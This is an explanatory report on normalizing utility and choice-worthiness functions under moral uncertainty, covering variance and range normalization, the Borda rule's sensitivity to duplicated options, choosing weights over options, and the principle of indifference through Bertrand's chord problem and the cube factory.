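# The choice of a uniform measure when normalizing utilities over infinite outcome spaces

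## How variance normalization puts utilities on one scale

Variance normalization is a method for adding up utility functions that share no common unit. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that a person or theory ranks as better. Economists need to add such functions when they weigh one person's preferences against another's, and moral philosophers need to when someone is unsure which of several ethical theories is correct and wants to take them all into account. The method rescales each function so that all have the same spread of values, then adds them. Measuring spread requires deciding how much each outcome counts. Counting outcomes equally is natural when there are three, but it is much less clear what this would mean when there are infinitely many, such as every possible temperature of a room. Different answers give the functions different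 amounts of influence on the total.

### Preferences without a unit

The numbers in a utility function come from preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. The ranking alone doesn't show whether Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam, but preferences over lotteries do. Suppose the traveller is indifferent between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok's utility is then three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's, or 0.75 if Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. This equals the lottery's expected utility, which is the sum of each prize's utility times its probability.

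The choice of 0 for Amsterdam and 1 for Cardiff was arbitrary. If Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok has to be 4. This new function is 4u + 1, where u is the old one, and it represents the same preferences. So does any function au + b with a positive, which is called a positive affine transformation of u. It turns every expected utility E into aE + b, so the ranking of lotteries doesn't change. The ratios between gaps in utility don't change either. On both scales, the gap between Amsterdam and Bangkok is three times the gap between Bangkok and Cardiff. Arbital's *Utility function* gives an example in which no ice cream has utility 0, vanilla 5 and chocolate 8. The meaningful information in those numbers is that the step from vanilla to chocolate is 60 percent as large as the step from none to vanilla.

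That content doesn't include how one person's gap compares with another's. Two travellers can share every number above even if Cardiff would delight one and be only the least bad option for the other.

Moral theories raise the same difficulty. A theory's choice-worthiness function assigns each option a number representing how strong the reasons for it are, according to that theory. A much-discussed proposal is that people who are unsure between theories should maximize expected choice-worthiness. They multiply each theory's number for an option by their credence in the theory (a degree of belief between 0 and 1), add the products, and pick the option with the highest total. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, treat comparing people and comparing theories as formally the same problem. They mostly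 discuss theories, but expect their results to be relevant to both.

Adding a constant to one of the functions doesn't change how such a sum ranks the options, since every option's total changes by the same amount, but multiplying a function by a constant changes how much it influences the ranking. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), which applies the weighted sum to training AI agents, gives the example of one theory measured in "utils" and another in "micro-utils". For the same stakes, the numbers in micro-utils are a million times larger, so the theory that uses them dominates the sum.

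Suppose there are three options, A, B and C. One utility function, u₁, gives them 0, 1 and 2, and another, u₂, gives them 100, 0 and 0. Credence is split evenly between the two functions, so we can leave out the common factor of one half and add the utilities. The totals are 100 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C, so A wins. But (1, 0, 0) represents exactly the same preferences as (100, 0, 0), and with those numbers the totals are 1, 1 and 2, so C wins. If we write u₂ as (k, 0, 0), where k is any positive number, A beats C only when k is greater than 2, so the winner depends on an arbitrary choice of scale.

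The sum lacks an exchange rate, a figure for how many units of one function count as much as one unit of the other. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, compares this to converting between national currencies, which requires a rate between the two but no world currency. Gustafsson criticizes the normalizing methods and doubts that believing in two theories commits anyone to a particular rate. Variance normalization is a proposal for setting one.

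### The rule

The rule needs three ideas from statistics. The first is a probability measure, which gives every set of outcomes a weight of zero or more. The weights of sets that do not overlap add up, and the whole space has weight 1. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) suggest picturing the space of options as a flat shape, with the measure as the share of the area each option takes up. They add that "probability" is a technical term here, so the weights need not be anyone's estimate of how likely an option is. In this report, a reference measure is a measure used to set the scale of utility functions.

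The mean m of a utility function is its weighted average: multiply the utility of each outcome by the weight of that outcome and sum. For the variance, take each outcome's distance from the mean, square it, and average the squares with the same weights. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, σ, which has the same unit as the utilities and says roughly how far a typical outcome lies from the mean. The normalized function is then

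u* = (u − m)/σ

and it always has mean 0 and variance 1. The arbitrary unit drops out. If au + b replaces u, the mean becomes am + b and the standard deviation becomes aσ, so a and b cancel and u* stays as it was. Statisticians know these numbers as z-scores and use them to compare quantities with no common unit. The one exception is a function that gives every outcome the same value. Its standard deviation is zero, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave it alone, which is harmless because it cannot favour any option anyway.

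With equal weights of one third, the example from before comes out like this:

| | A | B | C | Mean | σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.816 |
| u₂ | 100 | 0 | 0 | 33.3 | 47.1 |
| u₁/σ₁ | 0 | 1.22 | 2.45 | | |
| u₂/σ₂ | 2.12 | 0 | 0 | | |
| Sum | 2.12 | 1.22 | 2.45 | | |

C now wins, with 2.45 against 2.12 for A. The table skips the subtraction of the means, which would lower all three totals by 1.93 (to 0.19, −0.71 and 0.52) without changing the gaps between them. Multiplying u₂ by 1,000 has no effect either, because A's utility becomes 100,000 and the standard deviation becomes about 47,100, so the quotient is still 2.12. The exchange rate is σ₂/σ₁, about 57.7, so one unit of u₁ counts for as much as 57.7 units of u₂. The ranking still depends on credence, and A overtakes C once credence in u₁ falls below about 46 percent.

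### Equal say

Dividing by the standard deviation is one of many ways to remove the unit. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed making the distance between the best and the worst option the same for every theory, which amounts to dividing by the range. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Andrew Sepielli both objected that this kind of rule is arbitrary, because one could instead use the distance from the mean to the best option, or from the worst option to the mean.

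Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue that theories held with equal credence should have equal influence on the decision, which they call the principle of equal say. They motivate it with two cases in which a careless choice of scale lets one side determine the decision.

In population ethics, total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, and average utilitarianism ranks them by wellbeing per person. Suppose we set the exchange rate between the two theories so that they agree about worlds containing one person. In a world of eight billion, giving everyone one more unit of wellbeing then counts for 1 on the average view and eight billion on the total view. Someone nearly certain of average utilitarianism will still act as a total utilitarian in almost every real decision about population. If we instead make the theories agree about worlds of 10¹⁰⁰ people, the bias reverses,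 because the same improvement counts for 1 on the average view and less than 10⁻⁹⁰ on the total view. The theories give no reason to prefer either exchange rate.

In the second case, a person is 99.9999 percent sure of utilitarianism and has 0.0001 percent credence in a near-absolutist view about lying, on which a lie is wrong unless it brings a benefit as great as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If both views assign the same value to a life, which seems natural, then a lie is, in expectation, as bad as losing a millionth of 10¹⁰⁰ lives, or 10⁹⁴, and the person should not lie even to save a few billion people. In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) call it fanaticism when a theory dominates behaviour despite low credence in it. Their own remedy is to replace the weighted average with a median or a trimmed mean.

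Variance normalization keeps the credence-weighted average but first divides each theory's utilities by their standard deviation. Suppose a near-absolutist theory lowers an option's utility by 10¹⁰⁰ if it involves a lie, and such options make up a tenth of the total by weight. The standard deviation is then about 0.3 × 10¹⁰⁰, so a lie lowers normalized utility by about 3.3 units, however large the original penalty. If the theory has a credence of one in a million, the lie's effect on the weighted average is negligible.

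One might object that equal say rests on a confusion, because one can hardly be unfair to a theory as one can to a person. If a theory implies that little is at stake in a decision, the numbers ought to reflect that. How strong this objection is depends on the purpose of normalization. If the aim is to discover how two theories compare, fairness seems irrelevant, and Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord disagree among themselves about whether equal say matters there. They think it clearly matters for two more modest aims: deliberately limiting the influence of high-stakes theories, and reaching a decision when there is no fact about how the theories compare. MacAskill and colleagues consider only the second case. They argue that without a common scale, it makes no sense to say that stakes are higher in general on one theory than on another, so normalization cannot misrepresent how the stakes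 compare.

The principle can also be used to test rival rules, and range normalization does badly on this test, as two kinds of theory illustrate. A Bipolar theory sorts options into two clusters, with tiny differences inside each cluster and a large gap between them, such as a view on which violating rights is wrong and everything else is permissible. An Outlier theory puts most options close together, with a few extremes at either end, such as a bounded utilitarianism on which a handful of unlikely worlds are extremely good or extremely bad.

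Suppose two theories assign utilities to a hundred equally weighted options, each with a range of 1. The Bipolar theory puts half the options at each extreme, so its standard deviation is 0.5. The Outlier theory puts 98 options in the middle and one at each extreme, so its standard deviation is about 0.07. Range normalization treats the two theories as evenly matched, although two ordinary options often differ by the full range under the Bipolar theory and hardly differ under the Outlier theory. After variance normalization, the best and worst options are 2 units apart under the Bipolar theory and about 14 units apart under the Outlier theory.

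In the article's example, Sophie has 1 percent credence in an absolutist theory and 99 percent in a utilitarian theory whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer is at her door, and a lie would save her family. Under range normalization, the lie is as wrong on the absolutist theory as condemning ten billion people to agony is on the utilitarian one, so Sophie must not lie. This holds even if her credence in absolutism is 0.000001 percent, because that fraction of ten billion is still a hundred lives, more than the lie would save. Under variance normalization, the lie is only as bad as losing some small number of standard deviations of utilitarian value. How many lives that comes to depends on how much weight the reference measure puts on options near the two bounds, so Sophie's answer is only as well justified as those weights.

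The alternatives that Sen and Sepielli mentioned do even worse. Suppose one theory assigns value 0 to one option in a hundred and value 1 to the other 99, and a second theory is its mirror image, with one option at 1 and the rest at 0. Giving the two theories equal say surely means putting them on the same scale. But the distance from the mean to the maximum is 0.01 for the first theory and 0.99 for the second, so a rule that equalizes this distance magnifies the first theory 99 times as much as the second. Equalizing the distance from the minimum to the mean does the reverse. Variance normalization gives both theories the same scale because their variances are equal.

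Cases like these rule out some methods but don't single one out. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider two other measures of spread, the average distance from the median option and the average distance between two randomly chosen options, and find that these handle the cases about as well as variance does. They say that intuition doesn't clearly favor any of the three.

### Distance from the flat theory

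The article's firmer argument is geometric. A theory that ranks all options equally has a flat choice-worthiness function and no influence on any decision, whatever one's credence in it. For any other theory, with choice-worthiness function f, the functions 0.1f, 0.01f and 0.001f represent the same theory, but as they shrink they approach a flat function and lose their influence too. The distance between a theory's function and the nearest flat function is therefore a plausible measure of the theory's influence. In the article's analogy, every theory starts out flat with the same budget of credit and spends it on moving away.

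With two options, each function is a point in a plane, with the value of option A on one axis and the value of B on the other. The flat functions form the diagonal line where the two values are equal. The article plots three theories, at (−4, 1), (3, 4) and (4, 1). The shortest path from each theory to the diagonal meets it at a right angle, at the point where both coordinates equal the theory's mean. The first theory has mean −1.5, so the nearest flat function is (−1.5, −1.5), at a distance of about 3.54. For the other two, the distances are about 0.71 and 2.12. The theories' standard deviations are 2.5, 0.5 and 1.5, which are in the same 5:1:3 ratio as the distances.

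The same thing happens with n options and n axes. For a function with values p₁, …, pₙ, the squared distance to the flat function (a, …, a) is the sum of the terms (pᵢ − a)². Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives a = m, the mean, so the shortest distance is the square root of the sum of (pᵢ − m)². Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call this the standard deviation, since they define variance as a sum of squares. Under the usual definition, variance is an average, and the distance is √n times the standard deviation σ. For a fixed list of options, √n is the same for every theory, so it doesn't affect their relative scales. Theories are therefore equally far from the flat line exactly when their variances are equal.

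The argument depends on how distance is measured. It uses Euclidean distance, which is based on the sum of the squared differences along each axis. Summing the absolute differences instead would equalize the average deviation from the median. Counting only the largest difference would give range normalization, the rule under which Sophie should not lie. Of these three measures, only Euclidean distance treats every direction in the space alike, but the article concedes that it is not obviously the right choice. The geometry alone narrows the options to a family of methods, of which variance normalization is the most natural.

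A second argument, borrowed from voting theory, distinguishes them better. A person's voting power is the chance that their vote decides an election when every way for the others to vote is equally likely. The counterpart for a moral theory is the effect of a tiny extra amount of credence in it, starting from ignorance about how the rest of one's credence is distributed. Suppose the theory favours A over B by some gap. The chance that the extra credence tips the decision from B to A is proportional to that gap. The value of the change, according to the theory, is the gap itself, so the expected gain is proportional to the gap squared. The average squared gap over all pairs of options is twice the variance. Equalizing the expected gain across theories therefore equalizes their variances, provided that the same normalization is used to make the decision and to measure the gain. Equalizing only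 the chance of tipping the decision would equalize the average absolute gap instead. Including the gain seems to capture influence better, since a theory that changes only decisions with little at stake has little influence.

The variance can be taken over just the options on the table, which Sen's terminology calls a narrow account, or over all the options that might ever come up, which is a broad account. Narrow accounts lead to cycles, because when only two options are on the table, every statistical method picks the one with more credence in its favor. If one theory, with credence 0.4, ranks C over B over A, and two others, with credence 0.3 each, rank A over C over B and B over A over C respectively, then B beats A by 0.7 to 0.3, C beats B by the same margin, and A beats C by 0.6 to 0.4. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer the broad account partly for this reason, and partly because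 a narrow one cannot represent a decision as momentous on one theory and trivial on another. *Moral Uncertainty*, published the same year and with two of the same authors, favors the narrow account, with little confidence, on the ground that nobody could work out where an option stands among all conceivable ones.

The broad account quickly leads to infinite sets of options, which the geometric argument does not cover on its own. In a footnote, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues restrict the argument to decisions with finitely many options, all weighted equally. The geometric picture assumes both conditions, since it has one axis per option and adds the squares along all the axes with equal weight. They describe this as the simplest case, in which any method should at least behave well. They allow infinitely many decisions as long as each has finitely many options, but one must then average the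 variance across decisions, and they take the weights from the decision-maker's prior credences.

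## Why counting options is not enough even in finite cases

Most of the examples so far gave every option on a list the same weight. The weights then depend on the list, and most situations allow more than one reasonable list. A commuter who can walk or take the bus has two options, or three if the express and the local bus count separately. Walking gets a weight of one half on the first list and one third on the second, although the commuter can do the same things in both cases.

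### Two ways to flick a switch

*Normative Uncertainty* (MacAskill, 2014) discusses a case from the philosopher Graham Oddie in which changing the list of options reverses a decision. A runaway train is heading for five people. A bystander can do nothing, flick a switch that diverts the train to a track where it will kill one person, or push a large man in front of it, which kills him but stops the train. The bystander has 40 percent credence in utilitarianism, which ranks flicking first, pushing second and doing nothing last; 30 percent in a simple Kantianism, on which doing nothing is best and the other two options are equally bad; and 30 percent in a more sophisticated Kantianism, which ranks doing nothing first, flicking second and pushing last.

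These theories rank the options without measuring how much better one is than another, so there are no utilities to normalize. MacAskill instead uses the Borda rule, a voting method. An option gets a point from a theory for every option ranked below it and loses a point for every option ranked above it. The option's total is the sum of its points from all the theories, with each theory's points multiplied by the percent credence in that theory.

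| | Utilitarianism (40) | Simple Kantianism (30) | Sophisticated Kantianism (30) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −2 | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| Flick the switch | 2 | −1 | 0 | 50 |
| Push the man | 0 | −1 | −2 | −90 |

Flicking the switch scores 50 and doing nothing scores 40, so the bystander should flick the switch. But suppose the switch can move left or right with the same effect, and each direction is listed as a separate option. Doing nothing now scores 60, flicking left and flicking right score 50 each, and pushing the man scores −160, so the bystander should do nothing.

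The direction the switch moves makes no difference on any of the three theories, so the two ways of flicking it tie and their scores stay at 50. The result changes because both Kantian theories now rank doing nothing above one more option, which adds 60 points to its score, while utilitarianism ranks it below one more, which subtracts 40. Each further way of moving the switch would add another 20 points to the score for doing nothing.

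Listing a hopeless option more than once also changes the scores. If the list has one way to flick the switch but two ways to push the man, flicking scores 120 and doing nothing scores 60, so the gap between them grows from 10 points to 60.

Voting theorists know this as the problem of clones, candidates so similar to an existing one that voters rank them side by side. A theorem in *Cloning in Elections* (2014) shows that under the Borda rule, adding clones can give a losing candidate some chance of winning unless every voter prefers the same rival to that candidate. In an election, whoever puts the clones forward usually has a motive, but a person deciding between moral theories writes the list of options alone and can change the result unintentionally by describing one option in more detail than another.

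### The effect on variance

Variance normalization has the same weakness. With three options, A, B and C, and two utility functions held with equal credence, u₁ = (1, 0, 0) and u₂ = (0, 0, 1), both functions have a standard deviation of 0.471, so A and C tie. If we replace A with eight variants that neither function distinguishes, the list has ten options. Eight of them have utility 1 under u₁, so its standard deviation falls to 0.4. Only one has utility 1 under u₂, so its standard deviation falls to 0.3. Normalization then gives each variant of A a utility of 1/0.4 = 2.5 and C a utility of 1/0.3 = 3.33, so C wins. The exchange rate has fallen from 1 to 0.75 units of u₂ per unit of u₁.

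Adding more variants of A alone can't increase this effect much. With n of them, the ratio of the two standard deviations is √(2n/(n + 1)), which never exceeds √2. But if B has variants too, the ratio can grow without limit. With 500 entries for A, 500 for B and one for C, the standard deviations are 0.5 and about 0.032, and C beats A unless credence in u₁ is above 94 percent.

In less contrived cases the effect can be small. MacAskill and colleagues give an example with four options, where one theory assigns the values 18, 16, 6 and 0 and another assigns 10, 4, 4 and 22. Both have a variance of 54. Splitting the last option in two raises the variances to 59.2 and 66.2, so the second theory loses influence. The first option beats the last when credence in the first theory is above 40 percent before the split, and above about 39 percent after it. Few people know their credences that precisely.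 Still, the way options are listed should not affect the threshold at all, and the method does not guarantee that the effect will be small.

### Rules that ignore duplicates

Range normalization avoids this problem because repeating a value doesn't change the highest or lowest value. The table below compares it with four other rules when the list has eight variants of A. The first two columns of numbers show what each rule divides by, and the next two show the values of A and C after normalization.

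| Divide by | u₁ | u₂ | A | C | Same scale for a theory and its opposite? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Best minus mean | 0.2 | 0.9 | 5 | 1.11 | No |
| Mean minus worst | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.25 | 10 | No |
| Average gap between two random options | 0.32 | 0.18 | 3.13 | 5.56 | Yes |
| Standard deviation | 0.4 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 3.33 | Yes |

All five rules give a tie when A has one entry. When A has eight, only range normalization still gives a tie. Of the other four rules, dividing by the distance from the mean to the best option favours A, and the remaining three favour C. The last column shows the results of the mirror-image test from the previous section. Range normalization is the only rule in the table that passes both tests.

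Range normalization avoids this problem because it ignores duplicates, but that is also why it treats Bipolar and Outlier theories as evenly matched. Suppose a utility function has the values 0, ½ and 1 on three options. Adding 97 copies of the middle option produces an Outlier theory, with 98 options in the middle and one at each end. Adding 49 copies of each extreme option instead produces a Bipolar theory, with 50 options at each end and one in the middle. A rule that ignores duplicates has to give both theories the same scale as the original function. A rule that uses only a list of utilities can't both ignore duplicates and take account of how common each level of utility is. To do both, it needs more information about the options.

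### Weights that divide with the option

MacAskill adopts Owen Cotton-Barratt's suggestion to weight the options by a measure, so that splitting an option in two also splits its weight. Under the revised Borda rule, an option's score from a theory is the total weight of the options below it minus the total weight of those above it.

Suppose doing nothing, flicking and pushing each have weight 1/3. Their scores are then 13⅓, 16⅔ and −30, a third of what they were on the original list. If we divide flicking's weight between flicking left and flicking right, each way of flicking scores 16⅔ and the other two scores stay the same, so flicking wins on either list. This holds whether the division is even (1/6 each) or uneven (say, 1/4 and 1/12).

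MacAskill and colleagues apply the same repair to variance. In their four-option example, each option has weight 1/4, and the two halves of the last option get 1/8 each, so both variances stay at 54. In the eight-variant case, A keeps its weight of 1/3 however many entries it has, both standard deviations stay at 0.471, and A and C still tie. The repair works for any weights and any way of dividing them, because the mean and the variance depend only on the total weight on each utility level.

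MacAskill also claims that the Borda rule can now handle infinitely many options. Suppose infinitely many options rank below some option, with weights 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. Counting them gives no usable score, but their weights add up to 1/2. Since the weights of all options sum to 1, a Borda score can never be infinite. The claim is correct for the Borda rule but carries over only partly to variance. Utilities can grow without limit even though the weights sum to 1, so MacAskill and colleagues say only that they can normalize many unbounded theories, those where the weight on extreme options shrinks fast enough.

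### Which weights?

So the repair guarantees that splitting an option never changes the result, but it doesn't determine what weight the option should have had before the split. MacAskill remarks that the argument would hold equally well if doing nothing, flicking and pushing had unequal weights. That is true of the argument about splitting, but the bystander also needs to know which option wins, and that depends on the weights.

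Let the weights of doing nothing, flicking and pushing be a, b and c. Doing nothing then scores 20(b + c), and flicking scores 70c − 20a. Because the weights sum to 1, flicking is ahead by

70c − 20a − 20(b + c) = 70c − 20.

Flicking therefore wins exactly when c is greater than 2/7, or about 29 percent, however the remaining weight is divided between doing nothing and flicking. The original reversal occurred because pushing the man had a weight of 1/3 on the first list, which is above this threshold, and 1/4 on the second, which is below it. Whether the bystander should flick the switch thus depends on how much of the option space pushing the man takes up, even though no theory in the example ranks pushing first.

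MacAskill deliberately leaves the choice of measure open. He mentions several candidates, from a uniform measure over the positions and velocities of all particles to a person's own prior probabilities, but says that a convincing argument for any of them would take volumes. He thinks that in practice we can rely on an intuitive sense of how large an option is. For example, "Tim picks up a cup" seems to cover more possibilities than "Tim picks up a cup filled with whisky at two in the morning on 25 December 2013". Both cover infinitely many possible worlds, so this sense of size can't come from counting worlds and must come from something like a measure.

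The intuition in this example doesn't favour any one measure over another, because picking up a whisky-filled cup at that hour is one way of picking up a cup, and every measure gives a part no more weight than the whole. Neither flicking a switch nor pushing a man is a special case of the other, and few people have any sense of which has more weight, let alone whether either has a weight above two sevenths. Intuition might still be enough in cases where every measure that anyone finds reasonable gives the same result. In Oddie's case, weights of one quarter and one third for pushing the man both seem reasonable, and they give opposite results.

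### Levers and terrible options

In *Vive la Différence?*, Christian Tarsney argues that it looks extremely difficult to define a measure on options that is principled and general and doesn't lead to wildly implausible conclusions about what to do. The worry is that any natural measure of an option's size will depend on morally irrelevant facts about the situation.

Suppose the trolley case has two separate levers, either of which would divert the train, but one may have rusted solid. If only one lever works, the bystander has three options. With equal weights, pushing the man gets 1/3, and the bystander should pull the lever. If both levers work, there are four options, so pushing the man gets only 1/4, and the bystander should do nothing. Whether the bystander should let five people die therefore depends on the rust, which is irrelevant on all three theories. The repair does not help here,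 because a second working lever is a new option and not a finer description of an old one.

Options could instead count as one whenever every theory under consideration values them equally. Pulling either lever would then be a single option, diverting the train, with the same weight however many levers there are. This handles exact duplicates but not near-duplicates. In the example with eight variants of A, the variants merge into one option if neither utility function distinguishes them, and A and C tie. If u₂ instead assigns them 0, 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 0.007, there are ten distinct options again, the standard deviations are about 0.4 and 0.3, and C wins clearly. Differences of a thousandth of a unit have shifted the exchange rate from 1 to 0.75. A theory with almost no credence could have the same effect by distinguishing options that all the other theories value equally. Letting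 similar options share their weight would smooth out these jumps, but it would require deciding how similar two options are, which is no easier than deciding how large they are.

The weight of a single terrible option can matter even more. In an example from Tarsney's *Rationality and Moral Risk* (2017), a person with equal credence in two theories has ten options. The first theory values the two good options at 100 and 95, and the second values them at 95 and 100. Both value the next seven at 0. The tenth is worth 0 on the second theory but −10,000 on the first, where it is an abomination. This raises the first theory's standard deviation to about 3,007, compared with about 39 for the second. The second theory's preference between the two good options therefore counts 77 times as much as the first's, and it would prevail even if the person were 98 percent sure of the first theory. Without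 the tenth option, the two theories would be exactly balanced. Tarsney finds it strange that a disagreement about how bad a plainly bad option is should settle the choice between two good ones.

The example assumes equal weights. If the tenth option had a weight of one in a million, the second theory's preference would count only about 3 percent more than the first theory's. It would still break the tie, but it would no longer override a strong belief in the first theory. A suitable measure can therefore make the effect small, but someone would still have to justify the weight of one in a million, and choosing that weight because it gives the result we want would be circular.

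The best reply to both cases is to apply the measure to all conceivable options, not just the available ones, as the broad account from the previous section does. The weights then cover pulling the second lever whether or not it has rusted, and the abominable option whether or not anyone could choose it, so the particular situation can't change the exchange rate. Tarsney largely grants this, writing that sensitivity to irrelevant options is a powerful objection to the narrow account but arguably no problem for the broad one. MacAskill and colleagues can't use this reply, because they tentatively prefer the narrow account.

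But the broad account doesn't specify the weights either. It requires one for every conceivable option, and a mistake would distort every decision rather than just one. Tarsney also points out that a theory is much more likely to lack a well-defined variance over all conceivable options than over the few in a particular situation, and that this may be inevitable. Partly for such reasons, Tarsney prefers to compare theories through shared content where there is any. Many conceivable options also differ only by degree, such as how much money to give away or how far to turn a dial, so one can't list them all and weight each entry equally.

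## What "uniform" means on a continuous space

When options differ only by degree, the obvious substitute for counting them is to give equal weight to equal intervals on a scale. Probability theorists have argued about this step for more than a century, because they also use it to assign probabilities when they have no reason to favour one possibility over another.

The rule they rely on is the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when there is no known reason to expect one rather than another. The economist John Maynard Keynes named it in 1921, though the mathematician Jacob Bernoulli had stated it much earlier. For a die, it gives each face a probability of 1/6. The principle can fail even in simple cases. Norton's *Problems for Probability* retells Keynes's example of a book whose cover we haven't seen. We have no more reason to think the cover is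 red than not red, so red gets a probability of 1/2. By the same reasoning, black and blue each get 1/2, which brings the total to an impossible 3/2.

The usual remedy is to apply the principle only to the most finely divided list of possibilities, which doesn't work for colours. Visible light has wavelengths from about 400 to 700 nanometres, and one can split any band of wavelengths into narrower bands without end. Using single wavelengths doesn't help either, because there are infinitely many of them. If their probabilities are equal, they must all be zero, and these zeros don't determine how probable a band is.

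On a continuum, the principle has to apply to intervals. If all we know about a number is that it lies between 2 and 4, the probability of any interval in that range is its length divided by 2. This seems to be what equal weight should mean, and the probabilities stay the same under some relabellings. Switching from inches to centimetres multiplies every length by the same factor, which cancels out of the ratio, and moving the zero point changes no lengths. Van Fraassen (1989) points out in *Indifference* that length is the only measure, up to a constant factor, that stays the same when we slide an interval along the scale.

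So there is exactly one uniform measure on a bounded scale, once someone has chosen the scale. In *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, Shackel (2007) states a version of the principle for continuous sets that sets the probability of a part equal to its size divided by the size of the whole. The principle does not supply the measure of size, which has to be given beforehand.

Wavelength and frequency are both standard scales for light, but a distribution that is uniform over one is not uniform over the other. The bands from 400 to 500 and from 600 to 700 nanometres are equally wide, so they are equally probable if wavelength is uniform. In frequency, they run from about 600 to 750 and 430 to 500 terahertz, so if frequency is uniform, the first band is more than twice as probable as the second.

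### Bertrand's chords

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the best-known example of this kind in the late 1880s. Someone draws a chord of a circle at random. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle?

Let the radius be 1. The triangle's side is then √3, and a chord at distance d from the centre has length 2√(1 − d²). This is greater than √3 exactly when d is less than 1/2, so the question is how likely the chord is to pass within half a radius of the centre.

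Suppose we pick the two endpoints at random, with equal arcs of the circumference equally likely. We can turn the triangle so that one corner sits at one end of the chord. The corners divide the circumference into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than the side only if its other end lands on the arc opposite that corner, which happens with probability 1/3.

Or we could pick a radius, choose a point on it so that segments of equal length are equally likely to contain the point, and draw the chord through that point perpendicular to the radius. The chord is longer than the side exactly when the point lies on the inner half of the radius, so the probability is 1/2.

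We could also pick the chord's midpoint so that equal areas of the disk are equally likely to contain it. Every point inside the circle except the centre is the midpoint of exactly one chord. The chord is longer than the side exactly when its midpoint falls inside the concentric circle of radius 1/2, which has a quarter of the disk's area, so the probability is 1/4.

Using a finite list of chords does not give a definite answer either. In *A Discretization of Bertrand's Paradox*, Churchill and Williams (2026) construct finite sets of evenly spaced chords, pick one chord from each set with equal probability, and get the same three answers in the limit. With 100 evenly spaced points on the circle, for instance, 4,950 chords join two of them, and 1,650 of these, exactly a third, are longer than the triangle's side. With 99 evenly spaced midpoints along each of many radii, 49 out of every 99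 chords are longer.

Their construction for 1/4 puts equal numbers of midpoints on a series of concentric circles, but it contains an error. As printed, the circles are the same distance apart, which would put about half the midpoints within half a radius of the centre and give 1/2 again. To get 1/4, m circles need radii of √(1/m), √(2/m) and so on, which crowds the circles towards the rim and spreads the midpoints evenly over the area. Both arrangements look evenly spaced, but they give different probabilities because choosing the spacing of a fine grid also chooses a measure on the continuum it replaces.

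There are many more than three answers. Suppose we choose the chord's direction uniformly and its distance d from the centre so that dᵏ is uniform between 0 and 1, for some positive number k. The chance that d is below 1/2 is then (1/2)ᵏ. This matches the answer for a random point on a radius when k = 1 and the answer for a random midpoint when k = 2, and it is 93 percent when k = 0.1. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) proves that every answer from 0 to 1 is consistent with the principle of indifference, if the principle requires only that rotating the circle makes no difference.

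### The cube factory

In van Fraassen's cube factory example, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 1 centimetre (2 in the original), and we know nothing else about it. If side length is uniform between 0 and 1, the probability that a cube has a side below 1/2 is 1/2. But we could equally well describe the cubes by their volume, which also lies between 0 and 1. A cube with a side of 1/2 has a volume of 1/8, so if volume is uniform, the probability is 1/8. If face area is uniform, it is 1/4. Side length, face area and volume all describe the same possibilities, since each determines the other two.

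To see what happens, we need the idea of a probability density, a curve whose area above any interval is the probability of that interval. A uniform distribution between 0 and 1 has density 1 throughout. Suppose a quantity X has density f, and Y = h(X), where h is smooth and increasing. Then Y is at most y exactly when X is at most h⁻¹(y), so the two events have the same probability. Differentiating that probability with respect to y gives the density g of Y:

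g(y) = f(h⁻¹(y)) × (h⁻¹)′(y)

This is the change-of-variables formula. Its last factor is the length on the X scale that corresponds to a small unit of length on the Y scale. If h is decreasing, as it is for wavelength and frequency, we take the factor's absolute value.

If the side s of the cubes is uniform, then f = 1, and the formula gives the volume v = s³ a density of 1/(3v^(2/3)). This is 1/3 at v = 1, 4/3 at v = 1/8, and about 33 at v = 1/1000. If volume is uniform instead, the side has density 3s², which rises from 0 at s = 0 to 3 at s = 1. Switching from uniform side to uniform volume lowers the weight on cubes with sides below 0.1 from 10 percent to 0.1 percent and raises the weight on cubes with sides above 0.9 from 10 percent to 27 percent.

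A uniform distribution stays uniform only if the last factor in the formula is constant, which means that h changes only the unit and the zero point. Any relabelling that stretches some parts of the scale more than others makes the distribution non-uniform.

The same formula applies to the chords. Random's *Bertrand's Paradox*, part of an online probability course, derives the density of the distance d under each assumption. For random endpoints, the angle at the centre between the chord's midpoint and one of its ends is uniform, and d is the cosine of that angle.

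| What we pick at random | What is uniform | Density of d | Chance that d < 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two endpoints | The angle | 2/(π√(1 − d²)) | 1/3 |
| A point on a radius | d | 1 | 1/2 |
| A midpoint | d² | 2d | 1/4 |

Describing the cubes by volume doesn't alone change any probability. Sassoli de Bianchi (2026) notes in *Are quantum measurements universal?* that changing coordinates is harmless if we convert the measure too. If side length is uniform and we convert its density into a density for volume, the chance of a side below 1/2 is still 1/2. The conflict arises when someone declares volume uniform instead.

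### Every continuous distribution is uniform in some parameter

Side and volume are only two of infinitely many possible parameters, and together these parameters make almost any distribution count as uniform.

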